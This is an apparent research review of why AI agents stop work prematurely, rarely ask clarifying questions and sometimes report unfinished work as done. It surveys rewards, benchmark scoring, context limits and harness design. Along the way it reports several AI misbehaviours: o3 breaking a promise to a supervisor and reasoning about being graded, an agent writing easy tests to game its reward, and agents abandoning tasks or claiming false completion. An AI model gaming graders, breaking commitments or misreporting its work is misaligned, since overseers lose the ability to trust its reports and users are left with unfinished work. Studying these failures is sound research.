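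Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward seeking by changing a model's beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which graders reward one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes code in the style that graders reward in its documents, the model is following the grader rather than the user. The documents give graders and users different preferences because a model trained only on what graders reward might infer that users want the same thing.

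They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found it needed the tool to complete the task. The earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed graders reward completion, and 24% when it believed they reward honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

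This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader, but much weaker evidence about early stopping, which the tests did not measure. In the promise test, the belief that graders reward completion made the model go further to finish the task. Reward seeking should therefore cause early stopping only when a model expects a shallow check, and a model that expects a thorough one might work longer.

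OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes related changes in o3's reasoning. The share of samples in which the model mentioned that its alignment might be under test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on tests of ability. But reasoning about grading and oversight in general rose on both kinds of test. On an impossible coding task, for example, the model's reasoning mentioned "hidden tests" that might run after it submitted its answer. A LessWrong post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes OpenAI's reading of some of the transcripts.

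Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Openly stated guesses about graders are far too rare to explain most early stopping. A model might still act on such guesses without writing them down, but that is harder to test.

#### Easy tests that the agent writes itself

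*MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the clearest example of an agent learning to set itself an easy test. A Gemini model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of these tests it passed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write simple, correct tests that left most of the problem unchecked. Its training scores rose, but its code did badly on thorough, unseen tests. The researchers then kept the same scores but trained the test-writing step only on the score for the tests, so the model gained nothing from making its later work easier. The model then wrote better code despite lower measured scores. They repeated both versions ten times with different random seeds.

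The agent had only two steps and could not choose when to stop, so the experiment explains the easy test but not why agents stop early. The researchers had also told the model at the start to write bad code, to leave room for improvement. Even so, the result may help explain why the agents that Luo and colleagues studied checked their work almost every time but still missed many faults.

#### Anthropic's account of "laziness"

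Fu also cites Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), which defines agentic "laziness" as stopping work prematurely, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners. But the card does not link laziness to imagined graders. Anthropic says that agents were increasingly reaching their context limits during reinforcement learning. It trained Haiku 4.5 to track exactly how much context it had used, so that it could wrap up near the limit and keep working when the limit was far away. Anthropic found that this and other measures were effective against laziness, but the card gives no figures. A model that can't track its remaining context may stop early to avoid being cut off, which fits the time-limit calculation better than Fu's explanation.

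### Rewards that lengthen the work

By contrast, graders that compare written answers can score longer ones higher, and a model can learn to exploit this. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a length penalty wrote answers that rapidly grew longer, while its reasoning stayed about the same length. Rewarding length can therefore produce longer replies without more work behind them. An agent trained this way could write a long, confident closing report on a half-finished task.

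Agents can also learn to carry on too long. *CaPtain* (2026) describes robot agents that achieved their goal but failed to declare it. These missed finishes rose to about 20% per round of training, and the team responded by penalising every action after success. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites earlier research which found that coding agents stop only after many unnecessary interactions. Whether reinforcement learning shortens or lengthens an agent's work depends on what the reward encourages and how training treats long runs.

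### Telling rewards from short demonstrations

If rewards cause early stopping, it should become more common as reinforcement learning continues. If short demonstrations cause it, it should be common right after fine-tuning and then persist or fade. The evidence is mixed. The agent in *SWE-Master* took longer to submit its work after reinforcement learning than before, which fits the short-data hypothesis better. Shen and colleagues' agents got worse as they trained under a five-step limit, which fits the rewards account. Fu says the problem tends to be worse in larger, more capable models, but those models may differ in both their demonstrations and how much reinforcement learning they received.

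Changing the grader while keeping the demonstrations fixed is a more direct test. The length-penalty experiments come close, especially the one that applied four rewards to the same fine-tuned model, but they measured success and run length rather than how often agents stopped with work undone. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that penalises stopping too soon. Its model makes a picture, inspects it, and then either edits it or declares it done. The reward fell if the model stopped while the grader still judged the picture wrong, and rose with each edit that improved the picture. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model repaired 20.6% of the pictures that were wrong at first, and after reinforcement learning it repaired 64.9%. A reward can therefore make a model better at finishing work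 without new demonstrations. But this reward had several parts, so the penalty for stopping too soon may explain little of the gain.

Fu's remedies don't show whether agents learned to stop early from demonstrations or from rewards. Fu reports that better fine-tuning data reduces early stopping a lot, as the short-data hypothesis predicts. But "better" need not mean longer, and reinforcement learning starts from whatever habits the demonstrations left, so better data could help under either explanation. A crude loop that forces the agent to continue also helps, which suggests that the agents could have done more, but this too is consistent with both explanations.

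Højmark and colleagues' method could provide a cleaner test. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on documents saying that graders run only a few simple tests, and another on documents saying that graders check every requirement. Both copies would attempt the same long tasks, free to stop at any time. If the first copy left more work undone, beliefs about the grader would be part of the cause. Repeating the test before, during and after reinforcement learning would show whether the effect of those beliefs grew, or whether the agent already stopped early after learning only from demonstrations.

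## Tests that give no credit for asking or continuing

A public test can influence a model's habits even if the model never trains on it. Developers try many versions of a model, with different data and settings, and tend to keep those that score well. If a version that asks questions scores lower than one that guesses, they will probably keep the one that guesses, even though training never rewarded it for guessing.

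Suppose a test has 80 clear tasks and 20 ambiguous ones, and nobody answers the model's questions. Two versions of a model each solve 60 of the clear tasks. On the ambiguous tasks, version A stops to ask and scores nothing, while version B guesses and gets 8 right, so B wins by 68 to 60. If someone answered A's questions and it then solved 15 of the 20, A would win by 75 to 68.

This selection effect only influences which existing version of a model developers choose, whereas a reward in training changes the model directly. Selection therefore can't produce a habit that none of the versions has, but it can affect choices that rewards don't, such as which demonstrations go into fine-tuning. The two effects overlap when developers build training tasks in the format of a public test.

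Laboratories rarely describe how they choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the best scores a model reached at any effort setting. This shows how OpenAI chose the results to publish, but not how it chose the model.

### Why guessing scores better than abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests help explain why models still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

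"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software problems and a program tests the fixes. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains errors.

Their alternative is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. The expected score for answering is then

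p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above the threshold.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

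### From guessing to asking and continuing

Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for requesting clarification, but they don't analyse ambiguous requests. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones doesn't count as an error under the paper's definition. Applying the paper's argument to clarifying questions is therefore an inference.

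Suppose an agent sees two possible meanings of a request, thinks one of them is 60% likely, and could carry out either. The test gives one point for a correct result and zero for a wrong one, so the agent's expected score for guessing is 0.6. If nobody can answer and its question ends the run, it scores zero. If the harness prompts it to continue, it still has to guess and has used up a turn. With a user who answers, it could expect close to one point, so asking would be better unless the test deducted about 0.4 points or more for the question. If a wrong result instead lost 3 points, the expected score for guessing would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and stopping to ask would be better even if nobody could answer.

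But this argument holds only if the tests include ambiguous tasks. According to *iPrefBench* (2026), tests of agents that operate computers typically specify the task fully. Such tests penalize only needless questions, so a model that asks only when a request is unclear loses nothing. These tests give developers who rely on them no reason either to prefer a model that asks good questions or to remove that ability.

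The argument is even weaker for premature completion. Like a pass-or-fail reward, a right-or-wrong test favours the agent that continues, unless the test doesn't check the unfinished part or penalises extra time too heavily. Revision also earns points if it fixes something the test checks. However, a test that grades only the finished work gives zero both to an agent that admits the job is incomplete and to one that falsely reports success, so selection on that test does not discourage false reports.

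### What current agent tests reward

The best-publicised scores mostly come from tests without a user. A table by R&D World (2026) compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp, OSWorld-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. These cover software, expert questions, web searches, computer use and command-line work, and none normally includes a simulated user. None of the 40 rows in OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra shows how well the model asks questions. One row is an index that combines several tests, compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June 2026 the index included τ²-bench Telecom, a customer-service test with a simulated user.

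Simulated users seem to be a normal feature of research tests but rare among the scores that laboratories advertise, though no source gives a full count. Such tests usually follow τ-bench, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls widely adopted. In its 165 shop and airline tasks, a language model plays a customer with instructions the agent can't see, and the agent has to gather what it needs through conversation. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own test, TiGanEval, with 13 others that involve incomplete instructions or feedback on delivered work.

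The formats treat questions and extra work very differently:

| Test | What happens if the agent asks | What earns credit | Length or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Nobody answers | Code that passes all the tests | Set by whoever runs the agent |
| BFCL multi-turn | The next user message is the same whatever the agent asks | Correct results after every message | 20 steps per message |
| τ-bench | A simulated customer answers | The right final database and all required information | Usually 3 to 8 turns with the customer |
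| TiGanEval | A simulated user answers | Meeting all five requirements, with a separate score for the share met | 4 submissions, 120 turns and 360 tool calls |

The figure for τ-bench comes from *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026). According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), a quarter of the 800 entries in BFCL leave out a detail the agent needs.

Some tests give credit for partial work. OpenAI reports a partial score for OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, and *MAC-Bench* (2026) reports a progress score alongside the share of tasks solved. In *AgencyBench* (2026), a simulated user tells the agent which requirements it failed and why, and the agent can then improve its work. This rewards continuing, but only after the simulated user has found the faults, so a model could do well without learning to check its own work. *RealCLI* (2026) multiplies task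 success by a collaboration score, so an agent can't make up for poor collaboration by solving more tasks.

*MAC-Bench* limits each task to 5, 10 or 15 million tokens, depending on the workload, and runs each task once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a business test in which the simulated user can send at most ten follow-up messages. This message limit makes long questioning risky, but it doesn't favour guessing when the agent needs only one or two answers.

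Speed also matters to buyers. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. A preference for fast agents could lead developers to choose ones that stop early, although in this case the faster model also scored higher.

The telecom tasks in τ²-bench are evidence against the idea that agents stop early because tests don't penalise it. The agent has to guide a customer through repairs on the customer's own device, and *Think Before You Act* identifies giving up too early as the main failure. Giving up already lowers an agent's score on these tasks, so developers who use them to choose between models have a reason to prefer more persistent ones. The early stops that remain need another explanation.

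### Whether changing the scoring changes behaviour

Models can change how often they guess when a prompt includes the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models 4,326 factual questions in a revised version of their paper, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% unanswered. When told that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure, it left 1.5% unanswered.

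| Model | Scoring rule in the prompt | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

A developer comparing accuracy without a stated rule would prefer o4-mini, which made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini later, even though it often abstains, so the pressure from accuracy scores was evidently not strong enough to prevent the release.

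A second experiment is closer to a test of the selection effect. It added a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four, including from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. When each error lost a point, all four scores rose, including from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini and from 0.02 to 0.21 for Grok. A developer who selects by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard, while one who penalises errors would keep it. The experiment measures this incentive, but not how often laboratories act on it.

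The models abstained more as the stated penalty for an error rose, but not enough. With 3 or 9 points off for an error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing. Incentives explain some of the guessing. Overconfidence also explains some of it, because a model that overestimates its accuracy will answer when it should abstain or ask.

For agents, the evidence is less direct. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. TiGanEval reproduces this problem. A user might ask for a way to retry failed payments without realising that some payments recorded as failed had gone through, so a simple retry would charge some customers twice. The agent can learn this from the project's records.

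The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they received such a partial instruction instead of the full one. Each agent got feedback after up to four failed submissions, but this closed only part of the gap. The drop is consistent with developers having selected models on fully specified tasks, but also with the models simply not being good at finding missing requirements. Most failures involved evidence that the agent never opened or didn't use properly.

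Agents scored 16 to 34 points higher when told to treat the instruction as evidence than when told to follow it literally. They therefore already had some of the ability, and prompting brought it out, as both the tests account and the default version of the short-data hypothesis predict. However, the gain over an agent's ordinary behaviour may be smaller, because the comparison group was explicitly told to infer nothing.

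A test's design can also affect whether talking to the user helps an agent succeed. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), an agent fixes software while talking to a simulated user. When the researchers replaced every reply after the opening request with "the user is not available", success rates fell across models, even though the models were the same.

By contrast, the CollabLLM project did change a model, by adding a reward in training. According to *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, its researchers simulated the next few turns of a conversation and rewarded replies that led to good outcomes, so a useful question could earn credit. In a trial with 201 people, participants rated the documents they wrote with the retrained model higher than those written with the original. This supports the rewards account. To test the effect of selection, researchers would have to choose among saved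 versions of a model twice, once using a test with a user and once using the same test without one, and compare how the chosen versions behave elsewhere.

The link between public tests and agents' habits therefore rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. Laboratories also work on behaviour that the public tests don't score. Anthropic's automated audit tracks false claims of completion, among other things, and the company reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 makes them less often than earlier models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and can continue with other parts of the work while it waits. OpenAI published no score for this behaviour, so a high public score can't be the only reason a laboratory teaches a model to ask.

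## Memory limits and the software around the model

Agents could also stop early because they lose track of what work remains. A model works only from its context, the text that the harness sends it at each step, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens that text can contain. Reasoning often gets worse well before the context reaches that limit, an effect called context rot, so *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes a smaller "effective" window from the official one. On a long run, commands and their results fill the context until the harness has to remove some of the text.

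The usual method is compaction. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. When the context reaches 80% of its budget, the harness has a model summarise the history and keeps only the initial instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. A requirement the agent read in a project file two hours earlier survives only if the summary mentions it. Anthropic warns in *Scaling Managed Agents* that decisions about what to keep are irreversible and that it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need.

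Projects that outlast a single session have a worse problem, because each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", according to an Anthropic post quoted by VentureBeat. The post, *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, describes agents in later sessions that found a partly built application, saw that there had been progress, and declared the job done. To prevent this, Anthropic had a first agent turn the request into files that later sessions could consult. AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up of a talk by Anthropic staff, mentions one called "feature_list.json".

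### Context anxiety

Some agents wrap up before they have lost any context. When Cognition switched its coding agent Devin to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it judged that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left (*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 2025). Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to prevent this behavior, so Cognition added another at the end.

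Changing the apparent limit also worked well. Cognition turned on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. Because the cap kept the agent from remembering much more than before, these early stops probably depended on how much room the model appeared to have, not on lost information. Cognition gives no figures, so it isn't clear how many incomplete tasks this fixed.

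Anthropic had the same trouble with Sonnet 4.5 on long coding projects. Compaction didn't solve it, because the same agent continued with a shortened history and could still wrap up early. Anthropic instead used context resets, in which the harness clears the context and starts a fresh agent with a written handover. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". This time only the model had changed, so its training had evidently removed the habit, though Anthropic doesn't say which part of the training did so.

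*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured context anxiety in single answers. It gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The puzzles took from 7 to 4,095 moves to solve. A panel of language models read the reasoning and separated failures in which the model gave up, saying the task was too big, from those in which it tried and got the answer wrong. Giving up accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of those of Sonnet 4.5, the model that had caused Cognition so much trouble. A model's behaviour on a puzzle may therefore be a poor guide to what it does on a long run.

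Models that expressed this worry overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. But the models gave these estimates after answering, so the overestimates may not have caused them to give up. The worry also sometimes had some basis. At roughly ten tokens per move, the longest solution would take about 41,000 tokens before any reasoning, and the researchers put typical limits at 60,000 to 128,000.

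The researchers also fine-tuned a model on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such worry, and this reduced context anxiety by more than half. Demonstrations can therefore change when a model gives up, just as they changed where models ended their essays. This doesn't show that models originally learned to give up from demonstrations, let alone from ones that people wrote in a few minutes.

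*Context Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low when asked how many tokens its context contained. Underestimating the count should make it less likely to wrap up early. Telling models the token count improved their estimates, especially when the count appeared close to the question.

Newer models still differ in how they react to a nearly full context. Devoto and colleagues, at Nvidia, had four models answer questions about US government finances by searching a large set of documents. The models could compact their own history, and the harness warned them when the context was close to its limit. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the warning by giving its answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually compacted and continued. At small budgets, Opus scored lower when it managed its own history than when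 the harness compacted it automatically, so it may have been answering too soon, though some of its answers may have been ready.

Some models also compacted their context long before they needed to. When told to consider compacting only at 85% of a 128,000-token budget, Kimi K3 first did so at a median of about 84%. Without that instruction, it first compacted at 29%. Devoto and colleagues suggest that the early compaction comes from reinforcement learning, because Kimi K3's training penalised overly long runs. If they are right, training rewards cause part of what looks like a memory problem.

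### Early stopping in SkillHorizon

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how early stopping changes with task length. It includes 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. In the documentation tasks, an agent has to review and publish a set of linked pages. Each page depends on the current version of earlier pages, needs approval from engineering and security, and has a tracker entry that must match it. The shortest of these tasks have 6 to 10 pages and the longest 52 to 105.

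A scripted solver first completed every task. The number of tokens in its tool calls and their results determined the task's length, and the researchers sorted the tasks into five groups of 210, with upper limits from 64K to 1M tokens. The solver's run also determined how many tool calls the agent could make. If the solver made R calls, of which A carried out business operations, the agent's allowance was

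R + A/2

rounded up to a whole number. Agents therefore always had more calls than a known solution needed.

Five models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each attempted every task, for a total of 5,250 runs. On average, they met 90.4% of the goals in the shortest tasks and 46.8% in the longest. Only 169 runs failed because the agent ran out of calls. In 2,558 runs, the agent submitted a final answer that failed, and Liu and colleagues could measure both progress and unused calls for 2,445 of these. The table shows in how many of those runs the agent had met less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of its calls left.

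| Length of task | Failed final answers measured | Under 25% of goals met, over 50% of calls left | Share of failed answers measured | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 206 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 128K | 406 | 21 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 256K | 518 | 79 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 512K | 609 | 191 | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 1M | 706 | 381 | 54.0% | 36.3% |

More than a third of all runs on the longest tasks ended this way. The share of failed answers still rises, from 2.4% to 47.5%, when the cut-off for unused calls is 60% instead of 50%.

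Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell the most, from 92.3% of goals met in the shortest tasks to 21.3% in the longest. In the longest tasks, its median failed answer left 96.1% of the available calls unused. Grok 4.6 still met 73.4% of the goals in those tasks. In one logistics task, it completed all 256 bookings after 3,571 tool attempts, 170 of which produced errors. The harness therefore allowed long work, at least for some models.

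Gemini's figure is roughly what one would expect if the model had learned to stop after a certain number of steps. The longest logistics tasks took at least 2,232 business operations, which implies an allowance of at least 3,348 calls. If Gemini used the median 3.9% of that, it stopped after about 130 calls or a little more, close to the 122 to 139 operations that the shortest logistics tasks took in total. The estimate is rough because the median covers all seven businesses. A model that stopped because the task was so large might also stop at a similar point.

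The instructions let agents end a task "whether complete or incomplete" and told them to report what remained, so these agents weren't necessarily claiming success when they stopped. When an agent submitted a final answer, the harness prompted it to confirm the answer or continue working. Agents couldn't write code to automate the work, so the longest tasks took hundreds or thousands of separate operations, and some agents may have judged that finishing was impractical.

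### How much forgetting explains

The harness in SkillHorizon compacted the history at about 200,000 tokens, so agents on long tasks had more chances to lose information. Many steps depended on earlier results. The simulated business accepted the agent's first attempt at these steps 84.5% of the time when the results were still in the context, and 77.2% of the time when compaction had removed them. Further attempts narrowed the gap to about two percentage points, but agents needed twice as many extra checks after compaction had removed the results. The effect was largest in documentation, where first-attempt acceptance fell from 87.3% to 67.6%, and almost absent in research.

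Both figures come from the same 1,518 runs, so differences between models can't explain the gap, though the steps may have differed in difficulty. Agents could use their tools to look up anything that compaction had removed, which probably limited the damage. A seven-point drop that agents mostly recovered from seems too small to explain why so many stopped with most of the work undone. But the comparison includes only steps that agents attempted, so it doesn't measure how often they forgot that a step existed.

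In comparable groups of runs, agents met 37.0% of the goals when the harness never compacted the history and 71.3% when it did so at least once. Liu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show a benefit from compaction, because an agent that stops early never reaches the point where compaction starts. But it does suggest that many agents stopped before losing any of their history.

In one of the longest documentation tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after completing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. When the harness prompted it to confirm, it submitted again without doing any more work. The harness had not yet compacted anything, so lost history can't explain why the model stopped. Context rot, a misjudged limit or a habit from training still could.

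*BABA-Bench* gave similar evidence, since its agents stopped early even though the software kept an updated file of their findings. Missing memory is a more convincing explanation when an agent in a later session mistakes a half-built application for a finished one.

### The same model in two harnesses

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the finance tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model had succeeded on 9 of these tasks (18%) in the main harness, which they built from the testing frameworks Harbor and Inspect. It succeeded on 42 (84%) in Codex. Failed final answers fell from 38 to 8, and runs that used up their calls fell from 3 to 0.

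Codex differed from the main harness in three ways, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. In Codex, the agent called the business operations directly, while the main harness required it to write each batch of calls in a prescribed format. Requests from Codex also reached the model through a different provider route, and Codex used its own form of compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol may also be better adapted to Codex, since OpenAI makes both.

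The improvement may not have much to do with giving up early, either. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol met at least 85% of the individual goals in finance tasks of every length, but it rarely met the requirements for the whole task, which include final accounts, reviews and publication. Most of the 38 failed answers were therefore probably close to complete, and Codex may mainly have helped the agent finish or correct them.

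Even so, training data alone can't explain the gap, because the weights were the same in both harnesses. If short demonstrations had given the model a fixed limit on how long it could work, that limit should have appeared in Codex too. The result fits better with a habit that depends on circumstances. For example, the model might have learned to stop when a record looks like the end of its training examples, and one harness might produce such records more often. Measured rates of early stopping therefore depend on both the model and its harness.

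Devoto and colleagues made a narrower change, keeping the same harness but varying whether the harness or the model decided when to compact the context. The model also received extra instructions and warnings when it made the decision. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% on the government finance questions when it decided, up from 21% when the harness did. The gain shrank as the budget grew, as the missing-memory account predicts. But the scores measure correct answers, so they don't show whether the model had stopped too soon when the harness decided or had only lost the evidence it needed.

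### Taking the decision away from the agent

A harness can keep an agent from stopping early even if nobody knows why the agent does so. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a "/goal" command that does this. The user states a condition, for example that every test in a folder passes. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far, and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible to meet. If it is not yet met, Claude has to continue, with the smaller model's explanation as guidance.

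According to Anthropic's instructions for the command, the judge can't run commands or open files and sees only what Claude has put in the conversation. A confident false report could therefore mislead it, as closing language misled the judges Advani tested. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that such loops work best when the result is easy to verify, as with migrations and broken tests. He thought people should decide when work that needs design judgement is done.

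A judge that can use the product may catch more problems. An engineer at Anthropic built a harness with three agents: a planner that expands a short request into a specification, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that clicks through the running application. Before each stage of work, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as done, which for one stage meant 27 criteria. The separate evaluator was needed partly because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real faults, decided they didn't matter and approved the work, so the engineer had to revise its instructions several times.

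The engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making simple video games, once by itself and once in this harness. According to a table in walkinglabs' *Lecture 9. Preventing Agents from Declaring Victory Too Early*, the model working alone took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the game did not respond to the player. The three agents took six hours and cost $200, and their game was playable. The model could evidently work for much longer than it did by default. But the planner had also expanded the one-sentence request into a list of 16 features, so the second run took longer partly because there was more to build.

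Later models needed less of this help. With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the task into stages, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours on a program for making music. The evaluator still found a recording button that didn't record and audio clips that users couldn't move. The specification asked for these features, but the generator had left them unfinished.

#### Requiring evidence before an agent can stop

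In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Jason Liu (2026) tested a stricter rule that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. Each task comes with a list of the answers it requires. To finish, the agent must cite a recorded tool result for every answer. A program checks that the result exists, came from a successful call, and concerns the right subject and dates. It then recalculates any figure the agent derived. If a check fails, the agent receives the reason and must continue.

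Liu started Gemini 2.5 Flash from two points in each of 22 tasks, one where the work was complete and one where something was missing but recoverable. Liu repeated each start three times, so every stopping rule had 66 runs from complete work and 66 from incomplete work. Liu compared the evidence rule with an existing program that checks whether an agent may stop, the same program with its usual controller, and a language model that reads the full record.

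| Stopping rule | Premature endings, out of 66 | Complete work sent back, out of 66 | Completed with evidence, out of 132 | Average decisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing check | 47 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| Existing check with its controller | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Required evidence | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The evidence rule cut premature endings from 40 to zero, but only five more runs completed the task. Each agent had at most four decisions and three additional tool calls, so some may have needed more steps. Others may not have known how to find the missing evidence.

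The zero is also less surprising than it looks, because most of the planted faults broke a rule that the program checks. All the tasks were artificial, and someone had to list the required answers in advance. For a patient's case or a large software project, working out that list is often the hardest part.

### What a successful remedy reveals about the cause

A harness that blocks early stops will reduce them whether they come from short demonstrations, rewards or a failure to notice unfinished work, so the reduction is weak evidence about their cause. If the agent then completes the task, it could have done more than it did by default. That counts against the ceiling version of the short-data hypothesis, which holds that short training data limits what the agent can do.

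A remedy is better evidence of why agents stop early when it changes only one thing. Cognition's larger window gave the model no new information about the task and didn't force it to continue, so its success suggests that the model had misjudged how much space it had left. The judges in Claude Code and Anthropic's three-agent harness prevent the agent from stopping and also tell it what is wrong. Withholding the judge's reasons in half of the runs would separate these two effects, as would comparing a bare "continue" with a list of the missing items.

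## Why models rarely ask clarifying questions

Language models often fail to ask what an unclear request means, even when they can tell that it is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 short factual questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable reading. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on whether the person means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version. When the researchers asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers asked the same models to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer.

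The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was just a tendency to answer yes. The prompt in the second test also asked for an answer, which discouraged clarifying questions. The models were also old, and included GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5.

### How often coding agents ask

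Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CONTRA* that newer models also miss most of the questions they need to ask. They tested the models on 419 programming tasks that left out something important, such as how to handle an unusual input, and on 80 complete ones. Each model could ask up to five questions before writing its program. Another model compared those questions with a list of the ones each task called for.

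| Model | Share of the needed questions it asked | Share of its questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 45% |

GPT-5.5's questions were usually relevant, but it asked too few. The models ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have changed the results.

The models could think of many more of the needed questions when a program prompted them to. Fang and colleagues had each model list possible questions over several rounds, and after about four rounds the lists contained most of the needed ones. The lists also contained many useless questions, so the researchers filtered them. For each remaining question, the model wrote three programs based on one plausible answer and three based on another. The researchers ran all six on the same inputs and kept the question only if the two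 answers led to consistently different results. With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the needed questions, and half of the questions it asked were needed. Its failure to ask was therefore partly a default that software could change without training, but the default doesn't explain all of it, because the model still missed most of the needed questions.

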